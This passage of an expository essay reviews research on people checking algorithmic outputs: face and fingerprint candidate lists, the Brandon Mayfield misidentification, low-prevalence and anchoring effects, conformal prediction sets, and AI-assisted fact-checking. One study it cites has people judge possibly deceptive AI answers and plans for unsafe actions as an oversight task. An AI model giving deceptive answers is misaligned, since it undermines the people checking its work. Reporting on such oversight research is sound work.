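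In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adults and 39% of lists for children. Someone who rejected every list without looking would have been right on 50% but would have missed every fraud.

The second experiment included 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job. They were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a group of untrained people. The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but longer-serving officers did no better. They may have learned little from experience because an officer who misses a fraud seldom finds out.

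Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in cases of suspected fraud, were right 69.1% of the time. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, but when the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the others to say nobody matched.

People make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces even without a database search. In a 1999 experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a man among ten photos the researchers had put together, and were wrong 30% of the time. The photos to be matched were taken minutes apart, while the adults' passport photos were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing can make an applicant harder to find, but it can't explain why people so often picked someone from a list without the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the lookalikes the software had found.

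One unexpected result fits this explanation. Participants did slightly better on non-white applicants (52%, against 48% for white applicants), although people usually find faces of their own ethnicity easier. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more people to choose lures from when the applicant was white. The researchers had not planned this comparison and are not certain of the cause.

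In a benchmark test on 1.6 million police photos, the software put the right person among the first eight candidates about 90% of the time. Most of the errors in such a system may therefore come from the person who reads the list. The lists still help to catch fraud, since officers searching a million photos by eye would catch almost none. The people harmed are honest applicants whom an officer mistakes for somebody else.

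### List order and the software's verdict

Fingerprint lists normally start with the highest-scoring print. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how much this order matters by varying the position of the matching print. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 prints each, or 55,200 comparisons, as part of the examiners' normal casework.

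The matching print's position in the candidate list affected how often examiners missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes even though the right print was further down. They also spent longer on whichever print came first, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

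Examiners can reasonably concentrate on the top of a list if the match is usually there. But when the right print is missing from the list, the top candidate is the wrong print that most resembles the one being searched, and the examiner gives it the most attention.

Some systems also give a verdict on each pair of images. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some saw no verdict, while others saw the label "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched.

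The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the scale. The volunteers could still tell matching faces from non-matching ones equally well, so they were still looking at the faces, but they needed less evidence to call a pair a match when it was labelled as one. They trusted computers more than other people, yet both sources influenced them equally. Like the experiment with doctors that Sánchez describes, this result counts against a bias specific to machines. Average accuracy hardly changed because the labels were right only half the time.

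People rely more on an algorithm's verdict when they can see less of a face. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) used a similar task and covered part of one face in some pairs with a digital mask. When the faces belonged to different people, the label "same person" raised false matches from 16% to 21% without masks and from 13% to 33% with them. In a second study, telling people how often the algorithm was right reduced the extra influence it had when faces were masked.

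### Rare errors

At a border, software may compare a traveller's face with the passport photo, and an officer may check the result. Nearly all travellers carry their own passports, so the officer seldom sees a mismatch. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2014 study by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

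Part of the explanation is that people who expect a match adopt a more lenient criterion, which can be sensible if all mistakes count equally. The table shows the results for a checker with a discriminability of 2 who reviews 1,000 of a machine's answers and uses the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes.

| Wrong answers among the 1,000 | Caught by the checker | Missed by the checker | Share missed |
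|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 421 | 79 | 16% |
| 100 | 46 | 54 | 54% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

As the machine improves, fewer errors get through, but the checker contributes less, catching only one error in ten at the bottom of the table. An organisation that tested its checkers on a set in which half the answers were wrong would greatly overestimate how many errors they catch in practice.

Papesh and Goldinger's participants lost less than this. If their miss rates held for a machine whose errors fell from 500 to 100 per 1,000, the number of errors they missed would fall from 125 to 50. It would fall to 25 if their miss rate did not rise as errors became rarer.

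As the software improves, the checker will see fewer errors, but those errors will also be harder to spot if the improvements remove the easy ones first. In earlier work on face matching, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock found that people tended to struggle with the same pairs as the software.

But checkers don't necessarily defer to good software. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. The participants judged each pair first without the software's output and then with it. They knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The software was right about all 160 pairs, so they could have scored 100% by copying it, but none of them did.

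This is under-reliance, and it can occur alongside the low-prevalence effect. A checker may reject some of the software's correct answers and still miss most of its rare errors. The experiment can't show how many errors participants would have missed, because the software made none.

Matches are rare in the search for duplicate passports. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The officers in their study checked about 60 lists a day, so at that rate each would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. Duplicates would come up less often, since not every fraudster already has a passport in another name. In the experiment, half of the lists contained a match, so the officers may miss a larger share of matches at work than they did in the test.

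### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of the prints to other countries through Interpol. On 19 March, the FBI Laboratory concluded that one belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how this happened. An examiner marked seven places on the print where a ridge ended or split, and used them to search FBI databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, was fourth on the list. After settling on Mayfield, the examiner stopped comparing the other candidates, which was normal practice. A second examiner and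 a unit chief agreed with him.

In April, the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. The FBI sent the unit chief to Madrid to defend the identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed independent expert agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield after two weeks in custody.

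#### How the experts went wrong

The inquiry's chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* attributes much of the error to the similarity between the two men's fingerprints. The first examiner had charted 15 points on which the print from Madrid agreed with Mayfield's. Other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The independent expert said he had never seen or read of prints from two people that shared even eight.

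The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. The inquiry concluded that the examiner had seen them in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into blurred parts of the print from Madrid. Seeing Mayfield's print also led him to change his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, four of which he had read correctly the first time.

The examiners also noticed some differences but explained them away. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger, and they decided it came from a second touch.

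A coincidence like this is far more likely in a database search than in an ordinary investigation. Suppose one person in ten million has a finger similar enough to a particular smudged print to fool an expert. If the police already have an innocent suspect, the chance that he or she is such a person is one in ten million. A database of 47 million people will contain four or five such people on average, and the search will tend to put them on the list.

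One of the experts who reviewed the case for the FBI had spent 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' mistakes. He told the inquiry that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. This would be stronger evidence if we knew what share of correct identifications came from such searches.

The Spanish police, by contrast, had a reason to suspect Daoud before they compared his prints. Several suspects had blown themselves up during a police raid, and documents with his name were among the remains.

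Some experts who reviewed the case thought the examiners had trusted the search system too much. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General disagreed. The first examiner had already rejected the candidates from two other searches for the same print, and the system had ranked three people above Mayfield. The case is therefore better evidence that a strong lure can mislead examiners than it is of automation bias.

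Mayfield is a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The examiners did not know this when they identified him, but they had learned it by the time the Spanish police objected. The inquiry concluded that this knowledge probably made them less willing to reconsider.

The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The unit chief said that since 2001 he had never needed to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Verifiers who almost never see a wrong identification may stop expecting one. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because the independent expert made the same mistake, but that expert also knew what the FBI had concluded.

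### Proposed remedies

The FBI now requires examiners to analyse a crime-scene print and document what they see before they look at any candidate. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) links this rule partly to the Mayfield case. The examiner in that case had read four features correctly before the search, which suggests that the rule could help, but this is evidence from a single case. The rule can't make wrong candidates look less like the print, and by 2011 the FBI's criminal file alone covered more than 67 million people, giving a search many chances to find a close lookalike.

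Some fingerprint examiners want systems to shuffle the list and hide the scores. The position effects that Dror and colleagues found are a good reason to shuffle, but shuffling also removes useful information. An examiner who doesn't know which print scored highest has to compare all 15 with equal care, which takes longer and may lead to more missed matches if time is short.

The evidence for hiding scores is weaker. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare a photo of a robber with photos of three similar-looking men, each randomly assigned a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the man with the highest score 4.2 on average and the man with the lowest score 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom they identified as the robber, as each man received about a third of the identifications. Although all three men were presumably innocent,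 74% of participants identified one of them as the robber.

If a system gives a verdict, hiding the score may do harm. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only the verdict were as accurate as those who saw the score, but they were more willing to call a pair a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A system could instead reveal the score after the examiner has recorded a decision, and log any change to that decision.

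The case for hiding personal details is stronger. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one of three men as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as having served in the military. The man said to have committed similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, and the others received 26% and 23%. The participants were members of the public, and trained examiners may be more careful. But in a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and David Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That result is also a reason not to tell the second examiner what the first one decided, a practice the FBI now follows in some cases.

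Managers could counter the low-prevalence effect by planting test cases, such as known matches in the lists that passport officers check. White and colleagues suggest doing this to measure errors at work. Planted cases might also reduce errors, since Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed fewer mismatches when mismatches were common. But officers who expect more matches will also raise more false alarms, and every planted case takes time.

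Choosing better staff seems promising, because individual passport officers in the study by White and colleagues ranged from 20% to 85% correct. The specialist examiners' lead of about 20 points does not show what selection alone can achieve, because they also had more training and practice. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues tested selection directly in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), giving 114 students two standard face recognition tests and a version of the passport task, then a second version a week later.

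Students who did well on the standard tests tended to do better on the later passport task, but the correlations were only 0.41 and 0.46. Scores on the first version of the passport task predicted later performance better, with a correlation of 0.60, so an employer should test applicants on the work they will do. Even so, the researchers called the gains from choosing the best scorers "surprisingly modest". Averaging several people's independent decisions raised accuracy further.

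Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. With a very strong lure, they may all make the same mistake, as three FBI examiners and the independent expert did with Mayfield's fingerprint.

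## Short lists with a guaranteed hit rate

Most of the lists so far had a fixed length, such as eight faces or ten diagnoses, and researchers measured the coverage afterwards. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, a statistical method in which the designer instead chooses the coverage, say 95%, and the length of the list varies from case to case.

### How the method works

Suppose an image model gives each possible label a confidence between 0 and 1, and its designer wants lists that include the right label 80% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure, which has three steps:

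1. Run the model on some photos that it did not train on and that people have already labelled. Give each photo a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label, so that a high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take one of them as a threshold. With *n* photos and a target coverage of *t*, it is the score in position (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded up.
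3. For a new photo, score every label in the same way, and list each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Say a designer has nine labelled photos, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.92. For 80% coverage, the designer takes the eighth score, 0.75, so the list includes every label with a model confidence of at least 0.25.

| | Wolf | Husky | Coyote | Fox | List |
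|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new photo | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Wolf |
| Second new photo | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 | Wolf, husky, coyote |

The longer list tells the user that the model is less sure about the second photo.

The right label has an 8 in 10 chance of making the list because nothing distinguishes the new photo from the nine old ones. If we rank all ten photos by the scores of their right labels, the new photo is equally likely to take any of the ten places, and its right label makes the list if it takes one of the lowest eight. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is meaningless, though a poor model produces longer lists.

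For 95% coverage, the designer needs at least 19 labelled photos. With fewer, the method has to list every label. With nine photos, for example, it would need the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which doesn't exist.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to the average over many cases. If 90% of photos are easy, lists that cover 98% of the easy photos and only 68% of the hard ones still have 95% coverage overall. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, although some applied papers describe conformal lists as "personalized". The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of labelled photos the designer could have used, so coverage with any one set can miss the target. With nine labelled photos and a target of 80%, coverage is typically about 12 points too high or too low. With 1,000,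 the error shrinks to about one point.

The new cases must also resemble the old ones. If a hospital buys a different scanner, or a camera fogs up, the new images are not interchangeable with the labelled ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

Users also care ultimately about the consequences of their decisions rather than coverage, and a list is only a step towards a decision. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests that this is why conformal methods have had limited practical impact. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tries to guarantee a limit on severe errors in three kinds of medical images. It could certify a 5% limit for two of them but a 1% limit for none, because there were too few severe cases to test. Even a system that makes no errors needs about 300 test cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

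### Conformal lists against fixed lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of list in a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks with no help, with the model's top three labels, or with a conformal list. The researchers matched the coverage of the two lists and told people the figure. Neither list showed the model's ranking or confidence, and people could choose an unlisted label.

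| Task | Possible labels | Model's top label right | Coverage of conformal lists | Average length of conformal lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object seen for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 67% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to | 20 | 91% | 98% | 1.8 |

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with three labels. On the emotion task they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three labels.

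Both figures are far below the coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users of a list, one who always recognises the right label when it is listed and one who picks at random. With the three-label emotion lists, the first would be right 94% of the time and the second 31%. The real participants' accuracy was closer to that of the second.

Most of the benefit of conformal lists came from lists with only one label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer conformal lists, averaging 2.8 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of the same length, but fewer lists had a single label. A one-label list is a single suggestion that appears only when the model is confident, so much of the benefit came from knowing when to defer to it. On the emotion and name tasks, people would have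 been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's top label.

#### A trial with less favourable results

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images using 1,000 possible labels. Each person labelled four ordinary images and 12 altered with heavy blur, snow or frost, which were new to the model. People saw either no suggestions, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal list designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. They could also search for any other label.

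Average accuracy was 41% without suggestions and between 63% and 66% with each of the three displays. Differences between the displays appear when the images are split into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence in the right label.

| Images | Coverage of top ten | Accuracy with top ten | Average length of conformal list | Coverage of conformal list | Accuracy with conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
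| Easy, altered | 100% | 86% | 17 | 100% | 80% |
| Hard, ordinary, shorter conformal lists | 100% | 65% | 8 | 90% | 74% |
| Hard, altered, shorter conformal lists | 60% | 36% | 30 | 90% | 45% |
| Hard, altered, longer conformal lists | 20% | 30% | 91 | 90% | 51% |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, conformal lists clearly beat fixed ones only on hard, altered images. Fixed lists did at least as well on easy images, both ordinary and altered. Conformal lists also did better on the hard, ordinary images for which they were short, though that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that conformal lists are worse for ordinary images and better for altered ones simplifies these results.

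#### Why the two trials disagree

The conformal lists in Cresswell and colleagues' trial were shorter on average than the fixed lists, while many of those in Zhang and colleagues' trial were much longer, partly because of the choice of images. The conformal list had at most one label for 56% of the ordinary images that Zhang and colleagues could have used. But they wanted to study the effect of length, so half of the ordinary images they showed came from groups whose lists averaged 20 or 52 labels. One-label lists, which had helped most in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, were therefore much rarer than they would be in practice.

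The two studies' fixed lists also differed. Zhang and colleagues showed the model's top ten labels in order, with its confidence beside each, so people who saw 97% next to the first label could ignore the other nine. Cresswell and colleagues showed three labels with no indication of confidence, so people in that study could judge how sure the model was only from the conformal lists.

On hard, altered images, the conformal lists did better largely because they included the right label far more often. This coverage wasn't guaranteed for altered images. It was maintained here because the lists grew very long, and it was closer to 80% in other samples of altered images.

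A list with 90% coverage may still be useless if it is too long. On the images in the bottom row of the table, people without suggestions were right 52% of the time, about as often as those who had 91 labels to read. Showing the top ten labels lowered accuracy by 22 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing nothing might be better in such cases. However, on the images in the row above, conformal lists averaged 30 labels and nearly doubled people's accuracy from the 24% they achieved without suggestions.

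### Forbidding other answers

A designer can also require people to choose from the list. Accuracy is then zero whenever the list omits the right label, so average accuracy is *c* × *a1* and the break-even coverage is *b* / *a1*. If people are right 76% of the time alone, coverage has to exceed 76% for the list to help, even if they always choose the right label when it is listed.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports that participants who had to choose from a conformal list were more accurate than those who could also select "Other" and give a different label. This held across the whole range of coverage levels worth using. The study's 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about noisy images with 16 possible labels. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top label was right 84.8%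 of the time.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 1,000 lists with 95% coverage, 50 omit the right label. If people reject half of those 50 and then find the right label half the time, they gain about 12 right answers. But if they also reject 5% of the 950 lists that contain the right label, and would have been right on 80% of those by choosing from the list, they lose 38. People have to be good at telling which lists omit the right label to benefit from being free to reject them.

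Higher coverage requires longer lists, which make the choice harder, so the best coverage is below the highest possible. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a quick way to search for the best level. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a list of six would also have picked it from any shorter list that included it, so one answer provides evidence about several lengths. Their data support this assumption on average. People did better with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

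The participants were members of the public labelling everyday objects. A hospital would be very unlikely to forbid a doctor to record a diagnosis confirmed by a test just because a list left it out.

### People who would have been right alone

A person who knows the answer will still get it wrong if they must choose from a list that omits it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and measures it as the share of cases in which someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

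Suppose people label 760 of 1,000 images correctly on their own. The lists omit the right label for 50 images, including 30 that people would have got right alone. They also help people correctly label 130 images that they would otherwise have got wrong. Accuracy rises from 76% to 86%, but the harm, meaning the share of all images that people get wrong because of the lists, is 3%.

A designer can estimate this harm before anyone uses the lists by collecting people's unaided answers and checking how often the lists would have excluded a correct one. The designer can then lengthen the lists until the harm falls below a chosen cap. Straitouri and colleagues tried this with the noisy images and found that every system that left out any labels did some harm. A cap of 1% ruled out the most accurate systems.

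The estimate assumes that a list never misleads people when it includes the right label. Nobody can check this directly, because the same person can't judge the same image for the first time both with and without a list. If the assumption holds only on average, the harm in the example could be anywhere from 3% to 25%. People working alone get 220 images wrong for which the list includes the right label. In the worst case, they would make just as many errors on such images with the list, but all on ones they would have got right alone.

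People can also give up right answers that they are free to choose. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge material such as possibly deceptive AI answers and plans for unsafe actions. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared without the model's confidence and in random order, which removes the effects of list position. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

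These verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without candidates and 61.7% with them. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was not randomised, so the candidates may not explain the whole drop, but other results also suggest that candidates can mislead people. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying and 16% in a set about emotional conversations. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Sonnet's top candidate evidently attracted people strongly even when they did not know which one it was.

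### When two imperfect rankers beat one

The evidence so far comes from particular tasks and models. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied more generally when it helps to have an algorithm draw up a shortlist and a person choose from it. In their theory, the algorithm and the person each rank all the options, with some errors. The algorithm shows its top few, and the person picks the one they ranked highest.

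They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the chance of a ranking is proportional to *q*^*d*. Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for better rankers. The smallest interesting case has three items, A, B and C, from best to worst. If *q* is 0.5, each extra pair in the wrong order halves the chance of a ranking.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance | Shortlist of two |
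|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 | A and B |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 | A and C |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 | A and B |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 | B and C |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 | A and C |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 | B and C |

Someone who ranks this well puts A first in 12 cases out of 21, or 57.1%. Now suppose that the algorithm and the person are equally good and make their errors independently. The algorithm shows A and B with a chance of 12/21, and the person prefers A to B with a chance of 14/21. It shows A and C with a chance of 6/21, and the person prefers A to C with a chance of 16/21. Together they choose A with a chance of

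(12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21) = 59.9%.

The net gain of 2.7 points is the difference between two larger effects. In 10.9% of cases, the shortlist removes an item that the person had wrongly put first, and the person then picks A. In 8.2% of cases, about one in twelve, the shortlist does counterfactual harm by leaving out A when the person had put it first.

Donahue and colleagues proved that there is always some gain when the person and the algorithm are equally good, their errors are independent and the shortlist has two items, however many items there are in total. Their proof pairs each case in which the person rescues the algorithm from an error with one in which the person spoils its right answer. For example, if the algorithm ranks the items C, A, B and the person ranks them A, B, C, the person rescues the right answer, A. Swapping A and C in both rankings gives A, C, B for the algorithm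 and C, B, A for the person, who now spoils the answer. The swap removes one wrongly ordered pair from the algorithm's ranking but adds three to the person's, so the rescue is four times as likely as the spoiling. In general, the swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's, so each rescue is at least as likely as the spoiling paired with it.

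The gain depends on the person having an independent opinion. Someone who copies the algorithm's order will always pick its first item and be right 57.1% of the time, so the gain is zero. Donahue and colleagues instead model strong anchoring as a person taking the algorithm's ranking as the truth but making new errors in following it. In the example, this lowers the pair's accuracy to 47.6%, and they proved that such a person always does worse than the algorithm alone. In simulations with weaker anchoring, pairs could still gain if the list was short.

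The pair's accuracy also depends on which of the two is better. If the algorithm's *q* is 0.4 and the person's is still 0.5, the algorithm alone is right 64.1% of the time, but the pair only 62.3%. If those values are swapped, the pair is right 64.4% of the time, slightly more often than the person alone. Donahue and colleagues found that, with three items, a person can gain from a moderately worse algorithm, while an algorithm can gain only from a person who is almost as good.

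This is discouraging for using shortlists with AI systems that are clearly better than their users. But the theory assumes that the algorithm always shows the same number of items, so the person can overrule it even when it is nearly certain. In such cases a conformal list often has only one label, so people who have to choose from the list can overrule the model only when it is uncertain.

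## Checking facts in AI-written text

People checking a factual claim can often look up the answer, so an AI system that helps them can find a relevant page and show them its contents, as well as give its own opinion. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested which parts of such a system's output help people and which mislead them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

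They also trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. This AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

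### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. A group of 475 crowdworkers, who could search the web but had no help from the AI, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the crowdworkers' majority vote otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

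| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The figures in the top row follow from the other two.) People found the low-confidence sentences harder too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The improvement from sending some sentences to people is

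share of sentences sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them),

which here is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. If people had also decided the other 1,638 sentences, they would have got about 166 more of them wrong than the AI did.

This method can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong about 236 sentences, and no person saw roughly 125 of them because they were in the high-confidence group. Even flawless checkers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Among the sentences that people did check, about 40% of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so errors were too common for the low-prevalence effect to be much of a problem.

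The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the reported gain is probably slightly too large, but a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone. The AI rater is also old, and ordinary crowdworkers would probably outperform a stronger model on fewer sentences.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 low-confidence sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw AI arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate.

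| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Quoted evidence helped people on the sentences the AI got right and did no harm on the others. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced the largest gain when the AI was right, but also the largest loss when it was wrong.

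In the other groups, search results alone made almost no difference, so people seem to have benefited from the AI's selection of useful quotations. A verdict shown with the AI's confidence, but without evidence or reasoning, also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The harm occurred even though the screen warned people in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

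The harm from seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict when it was wrong is better established than the benefit of seeing evidence. The harm was far too large to be a likely result of chance. The benefit is less certain because nine groups had some kind of help, and even if none of it had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one group would differ from the unaided group by as much as the evidence group did.

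#### When a verdict is worth showing

The AI's verdict is more useful when the AI is right more often. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, their accuracy would vary with the AI's as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Person with evidence only | Person with evidence, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% |

When the AI's accuracy is below about 74%, people do better with evidence alone than when they are shown the AI's verdict. Above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than a person with either kind of help. Showing a person the verdict therefore gives the best result only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%.

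This calculation is rough because people may behave differently when the AI is confident about a sentence. It also compares the AI with one person, but a majority vote of several people is more accurate. An organisation may want a person to check the AI's work for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for the result.

### When the raters had more practice

To test how well the whole system could do, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quoted evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using that vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

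Much of that two-point gain may have come from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, people without help were individually right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier comparison of ten groups, an improvement about as large as the one evidence had produced.

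These practised raters no longer benefited measurably from evidence. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they had evidence. They may have become good enough at searching to find most of the information in the AI's quotations themselves. Showing them the full output, including a verdict and the AI's confidence, now did harm overall, lowering individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

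A developer who tested these displays on new raters would therefore choose one that didn't help the same raters later. As the break-even formula implies, AI help is harder to justify when people are more accurate without it.

### Passages and explanations in two other studies

An earlier experiment with an older model found much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT with a verdict on whether the claim was true. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten passages and was right 78% of the time.

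| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance, although overall, explanations appeared to be as good as passages and much quicker to use. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not notice which ones needed more attention.

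On these figures, people are more accurate on average with explanations than with passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, which is close to the 74% in the DeepMind experiment. Here too, the model alone was more accurate than people with its explanations.

Another group saw both the passages and the explanation. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they had relied on them. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that showing the passages cancels the effect of a wrong explanation.

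Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied a more routine kind of checking. An AI system had filled in a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some of the entries so that, on average, 30% were wrong. Then 162 people checked the entries using either the full article, the three passages that best matched each entry, or a language model's explanation of the entry.

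| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right entries accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
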